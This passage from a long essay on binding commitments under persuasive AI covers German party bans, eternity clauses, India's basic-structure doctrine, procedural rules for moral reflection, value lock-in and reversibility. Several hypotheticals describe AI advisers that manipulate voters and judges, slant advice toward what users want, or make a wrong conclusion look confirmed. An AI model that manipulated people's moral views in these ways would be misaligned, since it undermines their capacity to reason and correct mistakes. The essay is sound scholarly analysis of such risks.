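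By early December 2026 nobody had applied for a ban. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* reports that Social Democratic ministers wanted a working group to assess the evidence. The proposal did not reach the official agenda of that week's interior ministers' meeting because the CDU and its Bavarian sister party did not broadly support it. Many politicians in both parties want to wait for the Cologne court, whose hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026) reports that the AfD's co-leader Alice Weidel expects an attempt to ban her party in 2027.

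Meanwhile, the AfD may join the bodies that would have to act against it. Its politician Ulrich Siegmund was due to stand for election as premier of Saxony-Anhalt on 8 December. If he won, his government would cast the state's votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply for a ban. The interior ministers have prepared for an AfD colleague by dropping their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now take a decision and one minister cannot block the others. This also shows how readily people in office change a rule once they expect an opponent to benefit from it.

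### Limits the text does not mention

India's constitution, unlike Germany's, doesn't put any subject beyond amendment, but its judges have found limits in it. Article 368 lets parliament amend the constitution, usually by two-thirds of those voting in each house and a majority of all members. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms that affected its property. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any article but may not alter the constitution's "basic structure". The majority reasoned that amending a constitution means changing it while keeping its identity. Those judges gave differing lists of what the basic structure contains, including items such as democracy, secularism and the separation of powers.

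The judgment loosened the existing binding in one respect. In 1967 the Court had ruled that parliament could not reduce any fundamental right. The right to property was then a fundamental right, so the ruling protected large landowners. After 1973 parliament could limit property rights for land reform, as long as it left the basic structure alone.

The Court soon had to defend the doctrine. In 1975, during a state of emergency, parliament passed an amendment with a clause that put Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's disputed election beyond the reach of the courts. The judges struck down the clause but upheld her election on other grounds. A 1976 amendment declared that parliament's power to amend the constitution had no limits, and the Court struck down that declaration in 1980. These cases suggest that the doctrine can stop a government from removing the checks on itself.

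A doctrine this vague also gives judges a great deal of power. In 2015 the Court used it to strike down an amendment that would have given politicians a larger role in choosing judges. Perhaps this protected the courts' independence, but the judges were deciding a case about their own influence. The government also has influence over the judges. Within days of the 1973 judgment, it appointed one of the dissenters as chief justice, passing over three judges who were more senior and had ruled against it.

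### How an eternity clause ends

Yaniv Roznai's *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) explains why judges may reject an amendment that parliament passed by the correct procedure. A people uses what he calls primary constituent power to found a constitution, which then gives some body, usually parliament, a secondary power to amend it. Like a trustee, who may manage an estate but not give it away, that body may amend the constitution but not destroy it.

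By the same reasoning, no eternity clause can stop a people from founding a new constitution, because their power to do so never came from the old one. Article 146 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* provides that the Basic Law lapses when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. In 2009 the Constitutional Court left open whether the principles in Article 79(3) would bind the people when adopting such a constitution.

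The founders of the United States similarly got around the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation by declaring that ratification by nine of the thirteen states was enough to bring the 1787 Constitution into force among the states that ratified it.

An eternity clause is therefore a binding with an extremely demanding release condition. A society that discovers a moral mistake in its founding principles can still correct it by adopting a new constitution. But there are usually no fixed rules for adopting one. An assembly might sit for a few months and decide by simple majority, without the delays required for ordinary amendments. A persuader who can't get past Article 79(3) would have good reason to argue for a new constitution instead.

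Roznai adds that judges should interfere less when an amendment procedure resembles the making of a new constitution, with broad public participation and time for debate. That is sensible if the participants have thought the matter through separately, but broad participation is much less reassuring if the same source, such as a widely used AI system, has persuaded many of them.

### Who decides who is an enemy

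Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), argue that someone has to decide who counts as an enemy of democracy, and that no democratic procedure can make this decision fairly. A vote can't settle it fairly, because the dispute is about who should be allowed to take part. The decision is therefore arbitrary, and those in power can use it against their rivals.

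e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay by Udi Greenberg, who finds that militant democracy influenced the wartime United States government while it held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in camps. Croce (2024) argues more broadly in *Democracy constrained or militant* that Loewenstein's theory is a form of conservatism and can damage the democracy it is meant to protect.

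The NPD case is partial evidence against the charge of arbitrariness. The Court published its test, found that the party wanted to abolish democracy, and still refused the ban that the Bundesrat had requested. A decision made purely to get rid of a rival would not look like this. But the Court applied the same article in 1956 and 2017 with opposite views on whether a party's weakness matters, and the text did not require either view.

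Even an impartial court would make mistakes. For example, if governments accused 50 parties, 5 of them dangerous, and courts judged each party correctly nine times in ten, they would ban on average 4.5 dangerous parties and 4.5 harmless ones. Half of all bans would then be wrong, and that share would rise if governments accused more harmless rivals.

Alexander Kirshner argues for a limited form of democratic self-defence in *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014). He holds that people who oppose democracy keep their right to take part in it. The state may restrict them only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, and only as far as necessary. He thinks even a justified restriction makes a democracy less democratic, so the state should aim to bring the excluded people back into political life.

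Kirshner's limits greatly reduce the scope for abuse, and the 2017 test largely fits them. The limits don't fully answer Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection, because somebody still has to judge when a violation is close enough to justify acting. But if nobody ever makes that judgement, an openly violent party could drive other citizens out of politics.

### What bans and unamendable clauses have achieved

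Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, chose Finland as his first example of what militant democracy could achieve. Finland outlawed the far-right Lapua Movement in 1932 after an armed rebellion. The movement's supporters founded a new party within months and won 14 of the 200 seats in parliament the next year. Still, Finland remained a democracy, and by 1939 the party had only 8 seats.

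Turkey's Constitutional Court had less success with a larger movement. The court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor in 2001. Former members then helped found the AKP, which won the 2002 election and has led the government since. In 2008 six of the eleven judges voted to close the AKP as well, one fewer than the law required.

Spain may offer the best case for banning a party. Its Supreme Court outlawed the Basque party Batasuna in 2003 over its ties to the armed group ETA. ETA gave up violence in 2011, and a year later the Constitutional Court admitted a successor party that rejected violence. Kirshner would presumably approve of that outcome. But the police had also weakened ETA, so nobody can tell how much the ban contributed to its decision to give up violence.

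These cases suggest that a ban can break up an organisation and perhaps push its supporters away from violence, but rarely changes what a large group of voters wants. They can't show much more, because courts don't choose parties to ban at random. Some small parties would have faded anyway, as the German Communists were already doing, and the large ones had enough support to re-form.

The record of unamendable clauses is even harder to interpret. Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). Politicians may have dropped proposals that would have violated it, or they may never have wanted any. In 2008, Turkey's Constitutional Court used that country's unamendable commitment to secularism to annul amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. Many citizens saw the change as an extension of religious freedom, but the court treated it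 as an attack on the constitution.

Portugal's 1976 constitution protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. In 1989 parliament removed this from the list of protected principles but kept most of the others. This is fairly good evidence that such a clause gives little protection once most politicians want to remove what it protects, at least if the clause does not also protect itself from amendment.

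### When the persuader is not a party

Article 21 would be of little use against a persuasive AI adviser. It requires a party that has its own aims and leaders whose statements a court can attribute to it. A shared adviser might move the supporters of every party in the same direction without any party intending anything hostile. Dai's well-meaning adviser has no hostile aims either. The potentiality condition would not help separate dangerous advisers from harmless ones, since any adviser that most citizens use could succeed.

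The change might also come too slowly for anyone to notice an attack. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, warn that techniques that once protected democracies may not work against gradual erosion. If an adviser made people slightly less attached to free elections each year, a court might never have anything definite to forbid.

A society could restrict the adviser instead, for instance by keeping it out of a referendum campaign. This would do less harm than banning a party because it would take away nobody's vote, though people would lose whatever the adviser could have taught them. The guardian could also test whether the adviser moves people equally far in either direction, which is easier to establish than the overall character of a party with tens of thousands of members. But the objection about abuse still applies, because a government could single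 out the advisers that criticise it.

Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law is a better model for AI-assisted moral reflection, because a court only has to compare an amendment with the protected principles. The court doesn't have to find out who persuaded the public or whether anyone meant harm. But the clause blocks changes that come from learning as well as those that come from persuasion, so its value depends heavily on which principles it protects. It also doesn't prevent changes made without an amendment, such as judges coming to interpret "human dignity" differently.

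The judges are the weakest point in both bindings, because the adviser may persuade them too. In Germany, at least five of the eight judges must find that an amendment breaks Article 79(3) to strike it down, so an adviser that had already won over two-thirds of parliament would need to persuade only four more people. In India, the court adopted its doctrine in 1973 by a majority of one, so persuading one judge to switch sides would have defeated it.

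Long terms help protect a court from a party that wants to fill it with supporters. German constitutional judges serve a single term of up to twelve years, so a new majority has to wait for vacancies. But long terms do not protect against an AI adviser that persuades the judges already in office. A court is small enough to decide such a case without consulting an AI, which a whole electorate could hardly do. The judges would still read legal briefs and scholarship whose writers may have consulted the adviser.

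## Binding the procedure or binding the conclusions

People who doubt their own moral views may prefer to fix how they will decide moral questions and leave the answers open, rather than protect particular principles as Germany's Article 79(3) does. Anna, for example, could promise not to give her house away until she has heard a second adviser argue against it and spent three months without either adviser. Unlike a promise never to give the house away, this would leave her free to conclude that the charity should have it.

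### Why fix the procedure

The political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutions on similar grounds. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asked why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should still have such power over people's lives. His main answer, as Kis (2009) explains it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that individuals can't decide anything together until they have settled on a way of deciding. If the voting rule can be challenged at every vote, the losers can always demand a different one. Making the procedure hard to change therefore enables later generations to act.

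Holmes also argued that limits can make a ruler stronger. *Passions and Constraint*, St. John's review of Holmes's 1995 book of the same name, describes how Holmes drew on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century defender of absolute monarchy. Bodin advised the French king not to try to save souls or punish heretics, because such efforts were futile and provoked rebellion. Holmes thought a democratic majority gains in the same way from limits that protect public debate. St. John objects that Holmes refuses to admit any real tension between majority rule and limits on the majority. The objection is fair, since a majority that wants to silence its critics loses something when a rule stops it, even if the rule improves its later decisions.

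Waldron replied to Holmes that fixing a procedure is only a "pre-decision". Ulysses wanted to rule out a particular act, whereas a voting rule accepts whatever the voters choose. Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, and that people can have evidence of this even when they disagree about which decisions are correct. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding the result, and so has little reason to spend an evening checking what they have heard. A member of parliament has staff to do the checking and a realistic chance of affecting the outcome. Kis concludes that parliaments are more likely to decide well than referendums. His argument also applies to AI advice, because asking an adviser takes almost no effort but checking its answer still takes time. Each member of a 100-person panel would have more reason to check than each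 voter in a whole electorate.

In American law, the best-known defence of protecting the process comes from John Hart Ely. Ely (1978), in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, argued that judges should keep the political process open to people of all viewpoints and stop majorities from ignoring minorities, rather than impose the values they consider fundamental. Most of the US Constitution, he found, concerns how to make decisions, and the few attempts to fix particular values in it ended in repeal or in judges interpreting them away. For example, the states ratified a ban on alcohol in 1919 and repealed it in 1933. By contrast, five of the eleven amendments ratified between 1913 and 1971 extended the right to vote.

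MacAskill makes a similar case for humanity's long-term future. In his February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said that philosophers' utopias soon look dystopian, and that locking in today's best guesses would make their errors permanent. But only fixing obvious problems one at a time could miss a threat to humanity's existence. He therefore proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards something good. He compares this to the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, which he thinks locked in a process of deliberation that left room for experiment.

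MacAskill would also spread power widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and be less likely to improve them because nobody would push back. He makes a related argument for several democracies building superintelligent AI together. If five countries write the system's rules, each has an interest in making sure it won't help another country's leader seize power.

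Christiano adds a reason to settle the procedure early. Before Alice and Bob know which of them will end up more powerful, both would agree to treat each other with respect. Once one of them is much more powerful, that person has less reason to agree.

### Rules for moral reflection

A society that wanted to bind only its procedure might start with six rules.

| Rule | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
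|---|---|---|
| Free speech | A persuaded majority silences the people who still see its mistake | Advisers can produce far more argument than people can answer |
| Freedom to leave | A community traps its members in the values it has adopted | It achieves little if every other community uses the same adviser |
| Several independent advisers | One source moves everyone in the same direction | Similar training can give all of them the same errors |
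| Disclosure of who trained each adviser | An owner secretly slants the advice | It does not reveal errors that nobody intended |
| Periods of human-only discussion | An adviser keeps renewing its influence until the vote | People may repeat what their advisers told them earlier |
| No permanent delegation | Humans lose the power to correct an AI system's decisions | People may renew the delegation out of habit |

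Freedom to leave needs a limit in the long reflection. People who leave a community on Earth can usually come back or send word of what they have learned, but a group that leaves for a distant star may never be able to communicate with the others again. If an adviser has misled the group, nobody will be there to tell them, so leaving could lock in the mistake that the freedom to leave was supposed to help people escape.

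The rule against permanent delegation needs to require that people keep making some of the decisions themselves, as well as set a date on which each delegation ends. If AI systems made a country's decisions about animal welfare for thirty years, few people might remember how to make them. Humans would formally regain the power to decide, but they would have to ask the same systems how to use it.

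### Whether a procedure can be neutral

The rule against permanent delegation already favours one side of a moral dispute. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI systems could become much better moral judges than humans. If they do, the rule would keep humans in charge even though they are the worse judges. Freedom to leave likewise favours people who see membership of a community as a choice over those who see it as a lifelong duty.

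In replying to Waldron, Kis in effect concedes that useful procedures are not neutral. A procedure protects people from bad decisions only by making some decisions less likely, and one that made no difference to the outcome would not hinder a persuader. But a rule can make badly informed decisions less likely without favouring a particular answer. Disclosure and independent advisers come close to this, because people on either side of a moral question have reason to want them.

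It is much harder to be impartial about who takes part. Suppose an assembly of 1,000 humans must decide whether digital minds have rights. If digital minds have no vote, the humans have partly answered the question before discussing it. If each digital mind has a vote, anyone who can afford to run 1,001 copies of a mind that agrees with them can outvote all the humans. The assembly could allow one vote for each set of copies, but then it has to decide whether a copy is a separate person, which is also in dispute.

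Ely proposes protecting people who have no vote by tying their interests to those of people who do. In 1819 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax that applied to the Bank of the United States because the state had not chartered it. The Court said that Maryland could still tax the bank's land if it taxed all other land in the state in the same way. Ely explains that Maryland's landowners would never accept a ruinous tax on themselves, so taxing all land equally would protect the bank too.

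The method would do little for hens, because no voter will ever have to live in the cages whose size the law sets. It works better for people born in the next few decades, since many voters will still be alive to share the consequences, but not for people born in a thousand years. Humans could cast votes on behalf of hens, but someone would first have to decide how many votes the hens get, and that depends on how much hens matter.

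MacAskill's example has this problem. No enslaved person took part in the convention of 1787. The delegates counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the slave states more seats although enslaved people could not vote. They also barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808 and made that clause unamendable until then. The Constitution allowed Americans to abolish slavery by amendment, but they did so only after 78 years and a civil war.

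Ely admits that the Constitution was never neutral about slavery. He also grants that one can call fair participation a value, and claims only that protecting it differs from protecting particular goods. That may be enough for a court in a country that has mostly settled who its citizens are. Doerfler and Moyn (2022) reject even this, arguing that Ely's theory fails and that democracy is inseparable from ideology. But a biased procedure can still be better than another. A convention that included enslaved people would have been fairer than the one that met in 1787, even if it left questions about animals undecided.

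### Winning within the rules

An adviser can also persuade people without breaking any of the six rules. Suppose a society uses several advisers from different companies, and everyone knows who trained them. All the companies trained their advisers on users' ratings, and users tend to rate advice higher when it does not ask them to give anything up. When citizens ask whether the digital minds that work for them deserve pay, every adviser finds persuasive reasons to say no. Critics speak freely, and the citizens discuss the question for a month without AI. Four-fifths of them then vote against pay.

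The month away from the advisers achieved little because the citizens gained from the conclusion and did not want to question it. The digital minds, who lose from the decision, had no part in making it. A later vote could reverse the decision, but the citizens would still have the same interests. Procedural rules therefore protect people better against views they would abandon after some thought than against views that suit them.

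### Conclusions worth fixing

The ban on slavery is the clearest exception to the idea that people should fix only the procedure. Ely thinks the main point of the Thirteenth Amendment is that slavery is morally intolerable, though he says one could describe it as a rule about process, since slaves can't take part effectively in politics.

The supporters of the Corwin Amendment were also confident enough to entrench their view, so confidence can't justify the ban on slavery. A better reason is the ban's effect on later discussion. It lets formerly enslaved people speak, organise and vote, while anyone who thinks it is a mistake can still argue against it. The Corwin Amendment would have helped to exclude from that discussion millions of people well placed to say what was wrong with slavery. A similar argument supports fixed bans on genocide and on taking the vote away from an unpopular group,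 but it doesn't settle how people should treat hens.

Locking in even a good conclusion can preserve the mistakes made in writing it. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery but allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. After the Civil War, southern states used this exception to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to private employers.

A fixed conclusion also needs a procedure for applying it. Kis notes that constitutional principles are abstract statements that judges have to interpret. When the Thirteenth Amendment banned slavery in 1865, nobody was thinking about AI systems. MacAskill now suggests paying them for their work. If some AI systems turn out to have morally important interests, people will have to decide whether making them work without pay counts as slavery. An AI adviser that can't get the ban repealed could still influence that decision.

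### Making one's own values permanent

Suppose a company develops a treatment that makes a person's chosen values impossible to change. Clara wants it because she fears an adviser will talk her out of her concern for strangers.

There is a good case for letting her have the treatment. It binds only her, so Waldron's complaint that some people are binding others does not seem to apply. It protects her completely against later persuasion while she continues to use advisers for everything else. Refusing her would also impose the moral view that keeping an open mind is better than being steadfast, and a society that leaves moral answers to its members does not seem entitled to decide that for her.

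But the treatment would protect a view someone was talked into just as well as a sound one. Dai worries about people who adopt bad ideas and then ask their AI systems to lock them in. Suppose that each year advisers talk 2 per cent of the people with sound values into a bad view, and a fifth of those who hold it recover. The share who hold it then settles at about 9 per cent. If everyone who adopts it immediately makes it permanent, nobody recovers, and the share reaches about 64 per cent after 50 years.

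The result would be the opposite if everyone made sound values permanent at the start, because advisers could then mislead nobody. That protection makes the treatment attractive, but it depends on people's values already being sound.

The treatment also affects other people. If more than a third of voters permanently fix their opposition to a change, it can never win a two-thirds vote, and if more than half do, it can't win a simple majority either. The remaining voters could keep discussing the question, but they could no longer change the result.

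The proposal to fix only the procedure doesn't settle whether Clara may have the treatment. She may if it means leaving moral choices to each person, but not if it means keeping the discussion open. A version of the treatment that wore off after five years would be a better compromise. It would protect her from a particular adviser or a difficult period in her life, and she could review her values before renewing it. Each review would leave her open to persuasion but also give her a chance to correct a mistake.

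### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, and he accepts that this is paternalistic. Even if developers can make AI do what people intend, one of his largest concerns is that people will be able to lock in a view that is not good enough. He thinks totalitarian governments account for only a small part of this danger, although discussions of it usually focus on them. He is unsure whether a global democracy would do better.

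He can't oppose all binding commitments, because his own scheme needs some. Alice can think at her own pace only if Bob will not take her property in the meantime, and AI might make his promise much more reliable. One way to separate acceptable commitments from unacceptable ones is to ask whether anyone could lift them. If Bob's promise turns out to be a mistake, Alice can release him from it. If Clara's treatment were permanent, nobody could release her from it, and she would never want to be released.

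AI developers could enforce such a limit by training their systems to refuse to help people make their values permanent, as they already train them to refuse to help with biological weapons. The limit would then depend on a few companies. Christiano also suggests that some paternalistic restrictions could be temporary, with people relaxing them only after showing a reasonably high level of competence. There is no agreed test of competence in moral reflection, but with one, this would be a sensible condition for lifting the restrictions.

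A permanent rule against permanent commitments seems to violate itself, because the rule is also a commitment. John Stuart Mill faced a similar problem in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that normally justifies respecting their choices. His argument supports the rule but does not resolve the problem, since later generations may want to make a permanent commitment for reasons nobody has yet thought of.

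One solution is to apply the rule to itself. Dorf (2012) recalls in *The Aspirational Constitution* that Thomas Jefferson thought all laws should expire with each generation. If no commitment could last more than 20 years without renewal, the rule setting that limit would need renewing too. But if each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of success, the rule would have only about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. A single lapse might let somebody make a commitment that nobody could undo.

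It is safer to make a rule against permanent commitments harder to lift than the commitments it allows, and to accept this as an exception. Dorf's view of ground rules offers some support, since he thinks the benefits of such rules, like those setting terms of office, can readily justify the burden on later generations. A rule against permanent commitments has a similar benefit because it lets later generations change almost everything else.

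## Reversibility as the test of what to bind

If permanent commitments are dangerous mainly because nobody can correct them, people could bind themselves only where a conclusion would lead them to do something irreversible. Anna would then need a rule about her house but none about eating chicken. A guardian could often apply such a rule without judging whether an argument is good.

### The value of waiting

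The case for the rule comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how to choose between developing a natural area and preserving it when nobody yet knows what either is worth. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes their problem as a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to logging. If the authorities wait, they can learn more about the forest's value and still log it, but if they log it now, they can't use what they learn later.

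Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* by studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that planners choose irreversible projects too often when they replace an uncertain benefit with its average, even if they don't mind taking risks.

These planners overlook what economists call quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, can't undo the action and have a chance to learn more before they act. The argument is strongest for all-or-nothing choices and does not always hold when people can choose how much to do.

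Suppose a country has concluded, after long discussions with its adviser, that it should launch settlement ships it can't recall. There is an 80 per cent chance that the conclusion is right, in which case launching is worth 100, and a 20 per cent chance that it is wrong, in which case launching loses 400. Launching now is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0 on average. If the country instead waits, which loses 5, and learns whether the conclusion is right, it will launch only if it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 − 5 = 75 on average.

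In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) calculate this value by comparing what waiting is worth with and without the prospect of learning. If the country waited and learned nothing, it would have spent 5 and gained nothing, so waiting would be worth −5. The prospect of learning is worth the difference between the two, 80.

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that the standard design of AI systems leads them to make the mistake Henry described, committing too early because they treat a decision as a single calculation. The warning is fair for an adviser that only works out whether launching is worthwhile on average. But it need not apply to every adviser, since Fisher and Hanemann point out that an analysis needs no separate correction if it already allows for what people may learn later.

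### When the adviser controls what people learn

The figure of 75 assumes that the country learns the truth while it waits. Suppose instead that it keeps consulting the same adviser and that, if the conclusion is wrong, the adviser makes it look confirmed with chance e. The country then launches by mistake with probability 0.2e and loses 400, so waiting is worth

75 − 80e

If e is 0.5, waiting is worth 35. If e is 1, it is worth −5, because the country launches whether or not the conclusion is right and loses 5 by waiting. If an adviser also talks people out of correct conclusions with probability d, the country misses a gain of 100 with probability 0.8d, which lowers the value of waiting by another 80d.

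The danger is greater when people would otherwise have refused to act. If the chance that the conclusion is wrong is 30 per cent, launching now is worth −50, so without further advice the country would not launch and would lose nothing. Waiting is worth 65 − 120e, which is negative once e exceeds about 0.54 and falls to −55 when e is 1. A country that trusts the adviser will launch, though one that knew how often the adviser misled people could discount the confirmation and avoid most of this loss.

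Option value thus depends on later judgement staying sound, so a rule that only delays irreversible action is incomplete. People also need to protect their judgement during the delay, for example by spending time away from the adviser or consulting a second adviser who argues the other side. In the first example, each reduction of 0.1 in e is worth 8, more than the total loss from waiting.

Nobody knows how much such precautions would reduce e. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes AI agents that help people look after their values, lists how to tell moral help from manipulation as an open research question.

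### Three kinds of irreversibility

Some actions are physically irreversible. Extinction is the clearest case, and ships sent to another star may be impossible to recall. The rule works best for these actions because people who disagree about the morality of a launch can still agree beforehand that the ships won't be able to turn back. But even physical reversibility is often a matter of degree. Sunstein notes that people can restore lost forests, sometimes at enormous expense, and suggests asking how much it costs to reverse an effect rather than whether it can be reversed.

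Institutional irreversibility is harder to recognise, since a decision may still be legally reversible. Suppose a country gives digital minds the vote by an ordinary law, which parliament could repeal by a simple majority. If digital minds soon make up most of the electorate, a party that wants to repeal the law will need the support of voters who would lose the vote.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, describes another way that commitments can become hard to reverse. Values locked into systems of government can persist after people's moral understanding has moved on. If people's capacity to govern has meanwhile fallen below a critical level, they have to rebuild it in competition with highly capable AI systems. Nobody knows where that level lies, so a society might fall below it without noticing.

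The rule fails when people lose the wish to go back. Suppose a country gives 10 per cent of its income to poorer countries. Each year its citizens ask their adviser whether they are giving too much, then cut the percentage by a twentieth. They could restore the original figure at any time. After twenty years they give about 3.6 per cent, and hardly anyone wants to return to 10, because citizens have got used to each cut and compare the next one only with the previous year's figure.

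A rule that restricts only irreversible actions would not apply to any of these votes, yet the result may last as long as a settlement on another planet. If a mistake does 10 units of harm a year and people undo it after two years, the total harm is 20. If they stop seeing it as a mistake and leave it in place, the total reaches 400 after forty years, as much as the mistaken launch.

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives an extreme version of this process. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him slightly more willing to kill. One pill would hardly change him, and he could do a great deal of good with the money, so he plans to take five and stop. But after five pills, the idea of killing troubles him less, so he takes five more, and eventually he becomes a murderer. The essay suggests that Gandhi set a limit before he starts, which he could enforce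 by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill.

The country could set a similar limit on its aid. It might decide now that if aid falls below 8 per cent of income, any further cut will require a full review that starts from the original figure. Voters would then have to consider the whole change at least once.

A limit of this kind would also apply to moral progress, which often happens in small steps that nobody later wants to reverse. Britain gradually restricted child labour during the nineteenth century, and hardly anyone now wants to lift those restrictions. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, a law review article, accepts that one step can help cause another without logically requiring it, but adds that people have to take some first steps anyway. Creating a police department may lead to arming it and eventually to a police state,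 but societies still need police. So it makes sense for the limit to trigger a review rather than a ban.

Some proposals for AI assistants could make gradual change harder to notice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that anchors users to their present values may keep them from experiences that would help them grow. It proposes that assistants quickly update their models of what users value. This would help someone whose values had changed for good reasons. But if the assistant had caused the change, it would treat the new values as the user's own and base its advice on them.

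The paper also cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that people should choose by weighing the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant could support this by keeping a record of a user's earlier values and showing it to them every year. The user might still prefer the new values, but would at least see how much their values had changed.

### When waiting is not the safe choice

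Inaction can be irreversible too, though the rule seems to treat it as safe. Sunstein's main example is climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other lasting risks. He concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Elsewhere, he argues that taking precautions against everything would rule out every option, including doing nothing.

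In the launch example, suppose humanity faces a danger that only a distant settlement would survive, so waiting costs 90 instead of 5. Even if the country is certain to learn the truth, waiting is now worth −10, while launching immediately is still worth 0. The country should launch, although the prospect of learning is still worth 80. Fisher and Hanemann emphasise the distinction between the value of learning, which is never negative in their model, and the overall benefit of waiting, because an earlier critic had confused the two. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which people should then weigh against its costs as usual. They did not claim that an irreversible action must be wrong.

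Waiting also helps little if people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. A company that wants to know whether there is enough oil off California has to drill exploratory wells. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but how much depends on what a small trial can reveal. Similarly, a country unsure about settling other stars could begin with a base on the Moon, since people can come home from there.

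Trials are less informative when the experience changes the participants, as in Paul's example of becoming a vampire. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) warns that an AI can make such a choice look like an ordinary gamble by estimating the chance of success, even though the choice may change what people count as success.

Existing practices such as animal farming also do irreversible harm while they continue. A country can stop farming chickens in any year, but if chickens matter morally, the deaths of those it kills before then count against waiting.

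Once people count such losses, the rule often favours reform. A country that gives up chicken farming can start again if it later decides this was a mistake, though some farmers will have lost their livelihoods. The reform therefore needs little binding. But the test counts against some good reforms. Giving women the vote was hard to undo because women could then vote against losing it, and that security was part of the reform's value.

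### Agreements that depend on ignorance

Some beneficial agreements are possible only before people know how things will turn out. A homeowner can't buy fire insurance after the house has burned down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that the same may be true of agreements about a world transformed by AI, so insisting on long reflection first could destroy the chance to make them.

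Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would far prefer an agreement that gives them 5,000 each.

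The agreement becomes harder to reach as the winner becomes more predictable. At even odds, the two countries would need only 200 units between them to accept it, which leaves 98 per cent of the total to divide. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90 per cent, about 60 per cent is left to divide. At 99 per cent, only about 9 per cent is left, because the leading country would insist on at least 91 per cent of the total.

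These figures depend heavily on how governments value resources. A government that thought 10,000 units twice as good as 5,000 would gain almost nothing from the deal at even odds. Enforcement is also a problem because the country that pulls ahead would have a strong reason to break its promise. Forethought suggests that AI systems might enforce the terms even against the country that built them, but admits that these methods would be largely untested.

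Still, the example is a serious objection to delaying every irreversible commitment. The agreement has to be hard to undo, or it would be worthless to whichever country falls behind. Making it early may also keep more options open for humanity than waiting would, since neither country could then impose its values on everyone.

Forethought's case for private deals is weaker. In one of its examples, two people agree that one will pay the other if moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts, turns out to be correct. Because they can't settle the question themselves, they agree to let a particular AI model decide it at a future date. If that model can make a wrong moral conclusion look confirmed, it can also send a fortune to the wrong person, and a large market in such bets would give people a reason to influence the model.

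People might also sign before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and much of the wealth ended up with a few insiders.

Forethought proposes several safeguards:

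- People might have to pass a test of understanding before signing.
- Judges could cancel a deal that was clearly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time.
- A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10 per cent of their future resources.
- An agreement could cover only the next 20 years or so, with new negotiations before it ends.

The cap looks like the best protection against a persuasive adviser, because it limits the loss without requiring anyone to assess the reasoning behind a deal. A time limit is less suitable for the deal between the United States and China. If one country has become much stronger by the end of the term, it will demand a larger share, and both may spend the term preparing to renegotiate.

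### Matching the binding to the cost and likelihood of reversal

Since reversibility comes in degrees, the strength of a binding can too. If people act on a wrong conclusion, the expected harm is

rK + (1 − r)L

where r is the chance that they will go back, K is the cost of going back, including the harm done in the meantime, and L is the loss if they never do. Suppose K is 20 and L is 400. The expected harm is 39 if r is 0.95 but 210 if r is 0.5. In the latter case, halving the cost of going back would save only 5, so people should worry mainly about whether anyone would choose to go back.

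A change can be reversible even if some of its effects remain. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, compares reversal to cleaning up spilled flour, where most of the flour is easy to remove but the last specks are nearly impossible to find. People can therefore estimate K as what it takes to restore what matters most, plus any remaining loss.

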